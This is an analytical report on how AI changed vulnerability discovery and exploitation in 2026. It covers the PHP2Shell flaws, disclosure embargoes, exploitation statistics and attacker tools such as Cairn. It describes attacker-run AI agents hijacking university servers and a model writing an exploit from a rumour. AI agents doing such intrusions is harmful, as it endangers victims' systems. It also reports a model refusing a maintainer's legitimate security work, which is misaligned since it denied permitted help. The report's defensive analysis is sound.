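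Google also found that current attack systems are fast but leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. Many AI-written exploits do not work. Markovic reports that after the PHP patches in October, defenders had the extra work of sorting through such exploits, which people wrongly claimed were real.

### Finding a flaw from a rumour

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that attackers may not need to wait for a finished patch. He had fixed a flaw in a library for web servers that could let visitors request files outside the folder a website was meant to share. About ten minutes after he posted the fix for other developers to discuss, a website he ran received requests that tried to exploit this kind of flaw. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion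 that automated systems were watching public code. Madhavapeddy writes that releasing such a fix within a week or two is normally reasonable.

The timing suggests the connection but does not prove it. Automated scanners have tried this type of request on websites for years, often without knowing what software the site uses, so some of the requests might have come anyway.

Madhavapeddy then tested how much information an agent needed to write an exploit. Claude Fable refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one in under a minute from a vague description, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's worry that someone with only a rough idea of the flaw could have exploited it well before the public patch. This was one flaw of a well-known type, so a vague description might be much less useful for a subtler one, such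 as the OpenBSD flaw, which most models failed to explain even with a hint. Fable's refusal also shows a drawback of safeguards, because it denied a maintainer help with a task that another model completed.

Faster discovery is a problem for embargoes, in which the people who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret until a fix is ready, so that everyone who distributes the software can release the fix together. They have to tell other developers enough to write and test the fix, and some of that information may leak through public code changes or chat channels. A leak of the general subject used to do little harm if outsiders still needed days of expert work to find the flaw. If an agent can find it in a minute, even a discreet warning such as "prepare for an urgent update to the web library" might be enough to expose it.

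Willison therefore thinks that existing embargo practices no longer suit the speed at which vulnerabilities are discovered. Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing security fixes in private and releasing software continuously, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post. The reader also lists "virtual patching", in which a filter in front of a website blocks dangerous requests until the site's owner installs the real fix.

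These proposals have drawbacks. Private development keeps out volunteers who might have noticed a mistake in the fix, and continuous release leaves less time for testing. A filter works only if it recognises the attack, and an attacker who studies its rules may learn what the flaw is. An embargo can still be useful when few people know about a flaw and they can prepare the fix without leaving public clues. But someone else may find the flaw during a long embargo, since curl's maintainers often receive several reports of a flaw that is still private.

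### How defenders can respond

Developers can shorten the time between making a fix public and releasing it. Mozilla has moved the updates between Firefox's main versions from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes were equally likely to appear on any day and always went into the next weekly update, they would be public for an average of three and a half days before release. That is much shorter than 19 days, but still seven times as long as Mythos Preview needed to build all eight Firefox exploits.

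Automatic updates shorten the next part of the gap. Firefox downloads fixes in the background, so users only have to restart the browser. Microsoft can install some Windows fixes without a restart, and it releases fixes for the most urgent flaws without waiting for its monthly update. But as Cloudflare warned, faster installation also makes a faulty patch more likely to spread before anyone notices.

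Some of the delay comes from waiting for CVE numbers. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, which received about 20 private vulnerability reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, according to Craig-Wood, whom Willison quotes, so rclone's fixes are released with "CVE-PENDING" in the list of changes. Attackers can read the code on the first day, so a company that waits for a CVE entry before installing an update could give them a head start of most of a month.

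Other protections work even if nobody has found the flaw yet. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving important components to memory-safe languages such as Rust and adding defences that block whole classes of exploits. Mozilla did something similar when it made the prototypes in Firefox's parent process unchangeable. These protections make studying patches less useful to attackers, because fewer of the patched flaws can be exploited on computers that haven't installed the patches.

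Memory protections would not have stopped the attacks on BeyondTrust's customers, because that flaw let attackers run commands without corrupting memory. Madhavapeddy's library had a serious flaw even though OCaml is a memory-safe language. Companies can limit the damage from such flaws by giving each program access only to the files and systems it needs. A web server without permission to read private files can't send them to a visitor who finds a way to request them.

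deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers routinely use AI to check it, but warns of a dangerous period before then. That period may last longest for factory control systems, medical devices and household gadgets. Some of these can stop for updates only at fixed times, and others depend on a manufacturer to supply the fix, so their owners often can't update faster even if they know that an exploit exists.

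## The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known use it, including Wikipedia and WordPress blogs. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The developers had seen signs of one of them in 2024 but had not fixed it, partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use it. In the summer of 2026, researchers working with AI found a way to exploit it in less than two weeks.

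### The two flaws

Both were memory-corruption bugs. Websites written in PHP seldom have such bugs in their own code, because PHP manages memory for the programmer. But PHP itself is written in C, and a mistake in that code can affect every site that uses PHP.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, explains both flaws in general terms in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, involved PHP's limit on how much memory each page request may use. If a request reached the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave some data only partly set up and later treat it as complete. On one common type of server, this could happen before any of the website's own code had run, so careful programming of the website could not prevent it.

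The second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, was a use-after-free bug. After a fatal error, PHP could keep the address of memory that had belonged to one request and use it again while answering a later one.

Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) quotes the security company Wiz as saying that every PHP version of the last decade has at least one of them.

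### Warnings from 2004 to 2024

*php2shell*, by Calif, the security company that reported the first flaw, traces the flaw's history back more than twenty years. In 2004, the researcher Stefan Esser found a different vulnerability in PHP's memory limit and thought the exploit was too dangerous to publish. Two companies that sold exploits built their own. In 2020, someone reported on PHP's public bug tracker that running out of memory could stop PHP from deleting temporary files. The bug seemed harmless, and the report attracted little attention.

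In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it, and the security company Quarkslab carried it out over two months. The budget was too small to cover everything, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer working for the Foundation noticed the first signs of what became CVE-2026-109618. The security team suspected it might be exploitable but found no way to exploit it, and other flaws had clearer consequences.

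The team designed several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept. Work stopped and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions.

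### What AI contributed

In June 2026, OpenAI started a programme to help open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme as combining the company's best security models with expert human review. Calif joined the programme and began auditing PHP on July 30. It did not expect to find anything critical, because other laboratories had already searched PHP extensively with AI. The Foundation had taken part in a scan with Claude Mythos earlier that year.

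Calif's researchers asked questions based on Esser's work from 2004, and within a few days they had found enough to run code on a WordPress site. They then found two more reliable ways to exploit the problem. On August 11, twelve days after the audit began, Calif reported it to PHP.

Accounts of who deserves credit differ.

| Account | Who found the flaws |
|---|---|
| PHP Foundation | A PHP developer saw the first signs in 2024. Calif and OpenAI separately reported the cause on August 11, 2026, and Wiz and OpenAI later reported more ways to exploit it. |
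| OpenAI | Calif found one flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz independently found both. |
| Calif | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found the two flaws. Quarkslab's audit had come across the first in 2024. |

The middle row comes from an October statement, also called OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Greig (2026) adds in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif credited another researcher with the initial discovery and the exploit, and that the security company Trail of Bits found the same flaws.

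A person had already noticed the first flaw, and people who knew PHP's history told the model where to look, so headlines such as that of *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) overstate AI's role when they credit it with finding both flaws. But PHP's own developers had tried and failed to find a way to exploit the first flaw, and Calif found one within days of starting its audit. Wiz says the proof required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI made it much easier. Wiz sells security services and shares the credit, so it has an interest in making the work sound difficult, but the developers' failure suggests that it was.

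Several groups had already examined PHP with strong AI models before Calif reported the problem, which shows how much the questions people ask a model matter.

People did most of the work on the fix. The Foundation uses AI to check reports and exploits and to group reports with the same cause, but says a person makes every decision and works on every patch. OpenAI also says PHP's maintainers led the fix.

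### Seventy-one days to a fix

Once the team had proof that an attacker could run code, fixing the flaw became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Some worked on it full time, and eventually through weekends. The team still had other reports to handle. Between July 1 and mid-October, it published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a team member, describes a small group of volunteers and paid developers with limited time, who try to reproduce each report before judging it.

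The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report, about six times as long as it took to find the exploit. Some of that time went on giving software distributors the patch early and preparing protections with help from Wiz and Cloudflare.

Seventy-one days is within the usual 90-day limit for coordinated disclosure, but longer than the new limits that Project Zero and Anthropic will introduce in 2027. Under Anthropic's 30-day limit, publication would have been due about six weeks before the fix was ready, unless the company made an exception. A deadline might have helped in 2024, when the team could not decide between fixes, but it would probably have helped much less in August 2026, when the developers were already working as fast as they could.

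### How the secret got out

The developers planned to publish the fix on October 22. At around 15:00 UTC on October 20, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake and then deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation says this sped up other people's attempts to build exploits. That evening, PHP publicly warned users to prepare for an urgent update. The developers brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish at once because they were still packaging the fix.

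Early on October 21, the software company Chainguard released its own patched copies of PHP. PHP had scheduled its own release for 14:00 UTC, about 23 hours after the numbers first appeared. The Foundation says Chainguard's release let attackers study the fix while everyone else was waiting for it, and "disregarded weeks of work by many parties". Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about the accusation.

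In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation, but one that failed at the critical moment. The leak came so late that users lost little time. If the same video had appeared in September, while the developers were still working on the fix, every PHP site could have been exposed for weeks.

Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon runs decoy servers that record attacks, and it later found an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell dating from October 17 (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The attacker could have obtained the details from one of the many organisations preparing for the release, or found the flaws independently. If the details came from one of those organisations, giving more of them advance notice increased the risk. If the attacker found the flaws independently, attackers were only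 slightly behind defenders, and keeping the flaws secret for longer would have been more dangerous.

### Websites offline

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline around October 21, many before the patch was available (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). Nintendo suspended some services. The European Union, Germany, Japan, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands all issued warnings. Scribner reports that website operators were also advised to shut down their sites if they didn't have time to patch them.

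Cloudflare switched on filters at 03:02 UTC, about eleven hours before the scheduled release. The filters blocked traffic that looked like an attempt to exploit the flaws, but only for websites that receive their visitors through Cloudflare. Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP developer who knew the details, said the only real protection was to update.

Some site owners did not need to do anything. On the day of the release, the hosting service WordPress.com told its customers that their sites were already protected (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). A hosting company can protect a very large number of sites by updating its own servers, while someone who runs a single server may not hear about the flaw for weeks.

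### Servers that will not get a fix

PHP's developers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5. They no longer update version 8.1 or earlier, although the flaws go back to version 5.4. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, according to Greig.

A count by VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious software, gives some idea of how slowly people update PHP.

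| Internet addresses | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified as running PHP | 5.1 million |
| Showing a version too old for updates | at least 758,000 |
| Showing one of the latest versions before the emergency fix | 85,000 |

Only about 15% of the addresses showed an unsupported version, far fewer than half, but the two figures measure different things. Many servers don't reveal which version they use, and one address can serve a large number of websites. The count also doesn't confirm that the servers running PHP are vulnerable. But fewer than 2% of the addresses showed a fully up-to-date version just before the fix, which suggests that many owners were used to updating late.

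The owner of an old site can move to a supported version, but the site's code may need changes to run on it, and there may be nobody available to make them. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security company Detectify, told Greig that sites left unchanged for years usually have nobody watching them either.

### The attacks that followed

Many experts expected attackers to use the flaws on a huge scale within hours. Greig wrote on October 21 that most attackers could use AI to build a working exploit in under an hour. The headline of *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) described a race to patch before "AI-powered hackers" attacked.

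By the morning of October 26, decoy servers run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The busiest hour so far had been that morning. Most of the addresses had sent only probes, but 171 had begun to send malicious code.

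Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 attacks that took control of decoy servers, which proved that real attackers could exploit the flaws. But Karimi had made the decoys unusually easy to attack, so the result does not show that the same exploits would work on ordinary websites.

Evidence of harm to real organisations was much weaker. On October 23, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. Two days later, it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. As of October 26, there were no known public reports of a successful attack on a real target. Some victims may not have noticed or may have kept quiet, but widespread takeovers would have been hard to hide.

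The difficulty of the exploit probably helped. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr noted that the whole industry had spent almost a week applying AI to the problem and still saw no reliable attack that worked on any server. The models that helped Calif had not made the exploit easy for everyone. But the head of Trail of Bits said the company had a private exploit that worked against ordinary servers with their normal defences switched on. If that is right, a skilled attacker could build one too.

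Whittaker, a security journalist, had expected mass attacks but concluded on October 30 that users had largely escaped them (*PHP had a rough week for security*, 2026). Whittaker gives most of the credit to coordinated disclosure, which got fixes to the largest hosting companies without revealing the details too early. But Whittaker thinks defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, and says a lot of the internet was still vulnerable.

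### Related flaws in November

On October 23, two days after the two fixes were released, someone publicly disclosed a related flaw that could also let attackers run code. It was apparently the one that *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) said would not get an emergency patch. The fix came on November 19, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026), so attackers had almost four weeks to study the flaw before most users could patch it.

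The November release fixed seven critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one existed because the original repair of PHP2Shell was incomplete. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw that again opened a similar route into PHP. Administrators who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

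curl's maintainers have seen the same pattern, where a published fix leads researchers to search the code around it. The extra attention is useful if developers can keep up, since these flaws were already there or came from a faulty repair. But the team that needed 71 days for the first fix now had several more to write, and some of the details were already public.

Mass attacks do not seem to have followed in November. Damage could still emerge later, because an attacker can install a backdoor on a server and leave it unused for months. Installing the patch afterwards would not remove the backdoor.

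### Old bugs that seemed harmless

PHP's security team gave the 2024 problem less attention because they knew of no way to exploit it. Many projects rank bugs this way, which was reasonable for a long time because building an exploit could take an expert months. If no exploit was known, a team could often safely work on something else first.

AI makes that judgement less reliable, because attackers can now use it to examine bugs that nobody would have paid an expert to study. Suppose a project has 200 old memory bugs that its developers consider harmless, and AI can turn 2% of them into attacks (the numbers are invented). Four of the bugs have become dangerous, although the code hasn't changed. The developers don't know which four, so they must either fix all 200 or have agents try to exploit each one, and an agent's failure to exploit a bug wouldn't prove it safe.

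Attackers can run the same search. The report from 2020 was on a public website, as are many thousands of others from open-source projects. An agent could read them and test the ones that involve memory.

Mozilla treats certain memory errors as exploitable without waiting for proof, a policy that would have avoided PHP's mistake. But each possible fix for PHP threatened to break working websites or add-ons, and it is hard to ask thousands of people to accept that for a danger nobody can demonstrate. A working exploit ended the argument by showing that leaving the flaw alone was the worst choice, so it helped the defenders even though it was also what they feared.

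### Whether users were better off

OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, AI found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's evidence is consistent with this, because the attempt of October 17 came more than two months after Calif's report. The main argument for the discovery is that someone else would probably have made it anyway. Wiz found the same problem independently within two weeks of Calif's report. Criminals or spies could have used similar models, and they would have had no reason to tell PHP. The flaw might then have stayed open until somebody noticed the break-ins, and no hosting company would have had a fix ready.

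But the discovery also helped attackers. Before October 20, perhaps a handful of people outside the disclosure process could have exploited the flaws. A day later, the flaws were public, and attackers could locate them by comparing the old and new code. As with other published fixes, the release made sites safer if they updated at once and easier to attack if they couldn't.

Whether the disclosure reduced total harm depends on how soon attackers would have found the flaws on their own. If attackers would have needed ten years, many old sites might have closed or moved to a newer version by then, so the disclosure exposed them to attacks they might have avoided. If attackers would have needed only a few months, those sites would have faced attacks anyway, and the disclosure helped protect the sites that could update. The attempt on October 17 and Wiz's separate discovery make the shorter time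 more likely.

The harm so far has mostly been brief website outages and a great deal of urgent work, which is small compared with the mass takeover experts feared. Defenders therefore seem to have gained from this discovery. But they had advantages that many projects lack, including advance notice to large hosting companies and an exploit that most attackers could not easily reproduce. An equally widespread flaw that was simple to exploit could have done far more damage in the 23 hours between the leak and the patch.

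## What attackers exploited in 2026

PHP2Shell did much less damage than experts feared, but one case can't show how often attackers exploit the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck counted the vulnerabilities exploited from January to June 2026, and Google counted those exploited from January to August. Both found that attackers exploited only a small share of reported flaws. VulnCheck found that the number exploited grew slowly, while Google found a large increase.

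### VulnCheck's figures for January to June

Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of real attacks first emerged in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the same period.

Garrity also checked whether attackers were more likely to exploit flaws that AI had found. He combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries, which gave him 1,061 flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that VulnCheck gives for all vulnerabilities. The 14 included flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Only one was among the 126 CVEs from Project Glasswing.

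The similarity of the two percentages is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 14 exploited AI-discovered flaws, the data are consistent with a true rate of about 0.7% to 2.2%. The general figure divides the 495 exploited flaws by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in those six months, but 148 of the 495 were more than a year old when the first evidence of an attack appeared. Without those, the figure falls to about 1.0%. Most of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, so attackers may be exploiting them slightly more often than other flaws of the same age.

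Attackers also had little time to exploit the AI-discovered flaws. Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak followed in May (The Next Web, *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*, 2026). The number exploited will probably rise as these flaws age.

### Whether exploitation got faster

VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to its first known exploitation fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Its other figures don't suggest that attackers are working faster. About 200 CVEs were exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

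| Time from publication to first known exploitation | Flaws | Share of the 495 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| Up to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 32% |
| One to two years | 56 | 11% |
| More than two years | 92 | 19% |

The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation can fall without attackers working faster. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 5, 20, 120, 700 and 1,500 days after publication, so the median is 120 days. If the next year they exploit three new flaws after 5, 20 and 120 days, but no longer start exploiting very old ones, the median drops to 20 days. Better monitoring can also shorten the measured time, because it ends when somebody finds evidence of an attack, which may be long after the attack itself.

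### Garrity's conclusion about defenders

Garrity concluded that better models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He called the effect of AI discovery so far "real but modest" and thought people had exaggerated it.

Software companies are finding many of the new flaws themselves, which is one reason to agree. The Next Web reports that Oracle patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 the same month and credited AI for the increase. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can often prepare a fix before anyone outside knows about the flaw.

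But the falling share of exploited flaws doesn't mean that users are safer. If attackers exploit 500 flaws in a half-year, users face those 500 whether the catalogue has 20,000 new entries or 35,000. VulnCheck's figures show that the sharp rise in new CVEs had not yet caused a similar rise in newly exploited flaws. They can't show how many attacks the extra fixes prevented, because there is no record of attacks that didn't happen.

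### Google's figures for January to August

Google's study covered two more months, when especially many flaws were reported. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Still, attackers exploited only one in every 431 flaws disclosed in 2026, Markovic reports.

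Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If Google's totals include all of these, exploited N-days rose from fewer than 3 a month to between 6 and 7. N-days therefore account for more of the increase, as Google Threat Intelligence Group also suggests, but the rise in zero-days is also substantial.

The flaws attackers exploited also became more dangerous. In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rated high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026, they exploited 75, about four times as many per month. Google uses this rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, often on a wide scale, and with a direct effect on the victim's security, as Greig (2026) explains in *Google*.

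Google also compared two groups of flaws, those it thought AI had probably discovered and the rest. The table shows how many in each group allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer over a network. The last row is what remains after subtracting the low and medium ratings.

| | AI-discovered flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
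| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium risk | 3% | 3% |

The AI-discovered flaws were more serious on average, but no more likely to be among the most dangerous. Google thinks the higher average severity mainly reflects where people tell the agents to look. Research programmes tend to point them at important infrastructure and at code that controls permissions. A human expert with the same assignment might also find a high proportion of serious flaws.

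### Why the two counts differ

VulnCheck counted more than three times as many exploited flaws as Google, in a shorter period.

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January to June | January to August |
| What it counts | Flaws of any age with first evidence of attacks in the period | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period |
| Exploited flaws | 495 | 141 |
| Average per month | about 83 | about 18 |
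| Growth | 10% over the previous six months | two-thirds more per month than in 2025 |
| Exploited share | 1.4% | 0.23% |

Part of the gap comes from old flaws. A vulnerability published in 2022 and first exploited in March 2026 would be in VulnCheck's count but not in Google's. But VulnCheck still has 347 without the 148 flaws that were over a year old, so its coverage must also be wider.

VulnCheck gathers evidence from many sources, and in the first half of 2026, 79 of them were the first to report that attackers were using a particular flaw. Patchstack, a company that tracks flaws in WordPress add-ons, had the most first reports, with 70. About a third of the 495 flaws were in WordPress or other systems for running websites. Google Threat Intelligence Group combines its own investigations with public reports it considers reliable, and acknowledges that it doesn't see every attack. It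 may therefore miss attacks on small websites that a specialist like Patchstack would catch.

The two also use different cutoffs. Google calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was available. VulnCheck counts flaws that attackers had used by the day the CVE was published, which may be weeks after the patch, as with rclone's fixes. Its 116 early cases may therefore not all be zero-days by Google's definition.

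Both growth rates can be right because VulnCheck compared early 2026 with late 2025, while Google compared 2026 with the average for all of 2025. If exploitation was already increasing during 2025, VulnCheck's method would show less growth. Google's period also includes July and August, when people disclosed more than 10,000 flaws a month.

### Missing AI discoveries

Both studies leave out many of the flaws that AI finds. CVE entries have no standard field for AI use, so researchers have to rely on credits and announcements. Companies that run software on their own servers can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE. VulnCheck found that Chrome's CVE disclosures had risen by 563% and suspected AI was the reason, but could not confirm which tools Google had used. Google later described its AI searches of Chrome, but a count based on credits for individual flaws could still miss most of the flaws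 those searches found.

These gaps could bias the 1.3% figure in either direction. Flaws that companies find and fix in their own products are probably attacked less often, so including them would lower the figure. But attackers who find flaws with AI have no reason to say so, and including those flaws would raise it. The group of "other" flaws must also contain many that AI found without credit, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

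### Zero-days that attackers exploited with AI

In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the criminals planned to use it in a large-scale attack, but Google's own discovery of the flaw may have prevented it. The case shows criminals trying to use AI to exploit unknown flaws, but it isn't evidence of widespread harm, since the attack may never have happened.

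On September 10, Amazon's security analysts found a server running Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents to test computer systems for weaknesses. An attacker was using Cairn against universities in East Asia. The server was unprotected, so the analysts could read the attacker's instructions and the agents' record of their work.

The attacker had given the agents a list of internet addresses and told them to gain control of the computers there. One of the computers ran MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical images. The agents found a flaw that let outsiders write files to the server, and used it about 11 minutes after they began examining how the program worked. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that they took full control of the server in a later session. The attacker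 then directed them to a second university that ran the same software.

Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because its analysts found no earlier fix, report or advisory. It is only moderately confident that the attacker had links to China, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on November 23, more than ten weeks after the attack.

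The agents that succeeded in eleven minutes failed in other attempts. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one that took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of user names and passwords. MONAI Label is a specialised tool that has probably had far less security testing than Firefox or PHP, so the case doesn't show that attackers' agents can find new flaws in those programs. But universities, hospitals and companies run a lot of software that hardly anyone has tested, and an attacker needs only one weak program on a network to get in.

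### More attacks in the autumn

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two assessments in November that seem to conflict. On November 3, officials said that discoveries of flaws were surging but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

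The second assessment offers a way to reconcile them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. Attackers were using agents to look for weaknesses such as forgotten access keys and unprotected services. They can break into many more organisations this way without adding an entry to a list of exploited CVEs. VulnCheck's and Google's counts therefore miss part of how AI helps attackers.

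According to the NCSC, agents give a typical attacker no new abilities, but they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. Many attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency also said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were still easy to detect because the agents made so much noise.

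The NCSC named six attack tools of this kind, including Cairn. Of these, Artex attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it in October to break into the European Commission's systems, and Martin reports that the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it. Martin gives no count of the attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

These reports come after the periods VulnCheck and Google covered, so they don't contradict Garrity's finding for the first half of the year, but they make it risky to assume that it still holds. VulnCheck's August data cover exploit code posted online, not attacks. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that by the middle of that month the company's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published proofs of concept and technical write-ups, already 87% of the number for all of 2025. Many of the items they rejected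 contained no exploit code, and fake AI-written examples had become common for well-known flaws.

### New flaws and faster attacks

AI can help attackers find flaws that nobody else knows about, or exploit known weaknesses faster and more often. Defenders need different protections against each.

| Case in 2026 | Was the flaw already known? | What AI reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals' exploit announced by Google, May | No | Helped to develop the exploit |
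| PaperCut, the campaign after disclosure | Yes | Probably helped to write exploits |
| MONAI Label, September | No | Found the flaw and exploited it |
| Attacks described by the NCSC, from September | Yes | Searched for weaknesses and used them |

Installing updates would have protected an organisation from known flaws that already had a fix. No fix existed for MONAI Label, so the universities that ran it could only have protected themselves by keeping the program off the public internet or limiting what an intruder could do after getting in.

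Most of the evidence suggests that attackers exploited known weaknesses. The NCSC found only known weaknesses in the attacks it examined, and Google attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws to N-days. But investigators are more likely to recognise an attack on a flaw they already know how to look for, so attacks on unknown flaws may be more common than these findings indicate.

### How much of the rise AI caused

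The number of flaws recorded as exploited could have risen because AI helps attackers, because they have more published flaws to choose from, or because investigators are noticing more of the attacks. Google's totals aren't enough to tell which. The US vulnerability database had recorded 45,207 flaws by July 27, which The Next Web describes as approaching the total for all of 2025. If the 2025 total was only slightly higher than that, attackers exploited a little under 0.28% of the flaws disclosed that year, compared with 0.23% in 2026, so the share did not rise in Google's data either. More disclosures alone could therefore explain the rise in the total, but they can't easily explain why the number of high-risk flaws under attack grew about fourfold.

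It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked from July to September. The true share could be much higher, because an exploit often looks the same to the victim whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon learned how the university attacks worked only because the attacker had left a server open, and Google's analysts found exploit_agent the same way. More careful attackers may be doing similar work without leaving such evidence.

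The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm. One flaw may let attackers into hundreds of organisations, as in the PaperCut campaign, while another may be listed as exploited after a few attempts against decoy servers. A better test of AI's effect would record, for many break-ins, how the attacker got in, what tools they used and how much damage they did. This would require victims to share far more information than most now publish.

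### What hurried patching costs

The surge in discoveries takes up defenders' time even when nobody attacks them. A person who spent one minute on each of the 10,740 vulnerabilities disclosed in August would need 179 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. By Google's count, attackers exploited only about 18 of the year's new flaws in an average month, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will exploit.

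The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. CISA now recommends installing some fixes within three days. How urgent a fix is depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much damage it could do and whether the vulnerable system is reachable from the internet.

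Hurried updates can also break things, as Cloudflare warned. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The case shows how much damage one badly tested update can do, although it is not evidence about AI, since the update was meant to help detect attacks and did not fix a vulnerability.

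Hurrying every patch could be a mistake. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that a company installs 1,000 fixes a year and testing reduces the share that cause an outage from 1% to 0.2%. Skipping the tests would mean ten outages instead of two. At Google's rate of one in 431, attackers would exploit two or three of the 1,000 flaws, and not necessarily at this company. Skipping the tests might still be worth the eight extra outages if it prevented one serious break-in. But the company could avoid most of those outages by rushing only the fixes that meet CISA's criteria and testing the rest as usual.

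## What the cases share, and the arguments over which side gains

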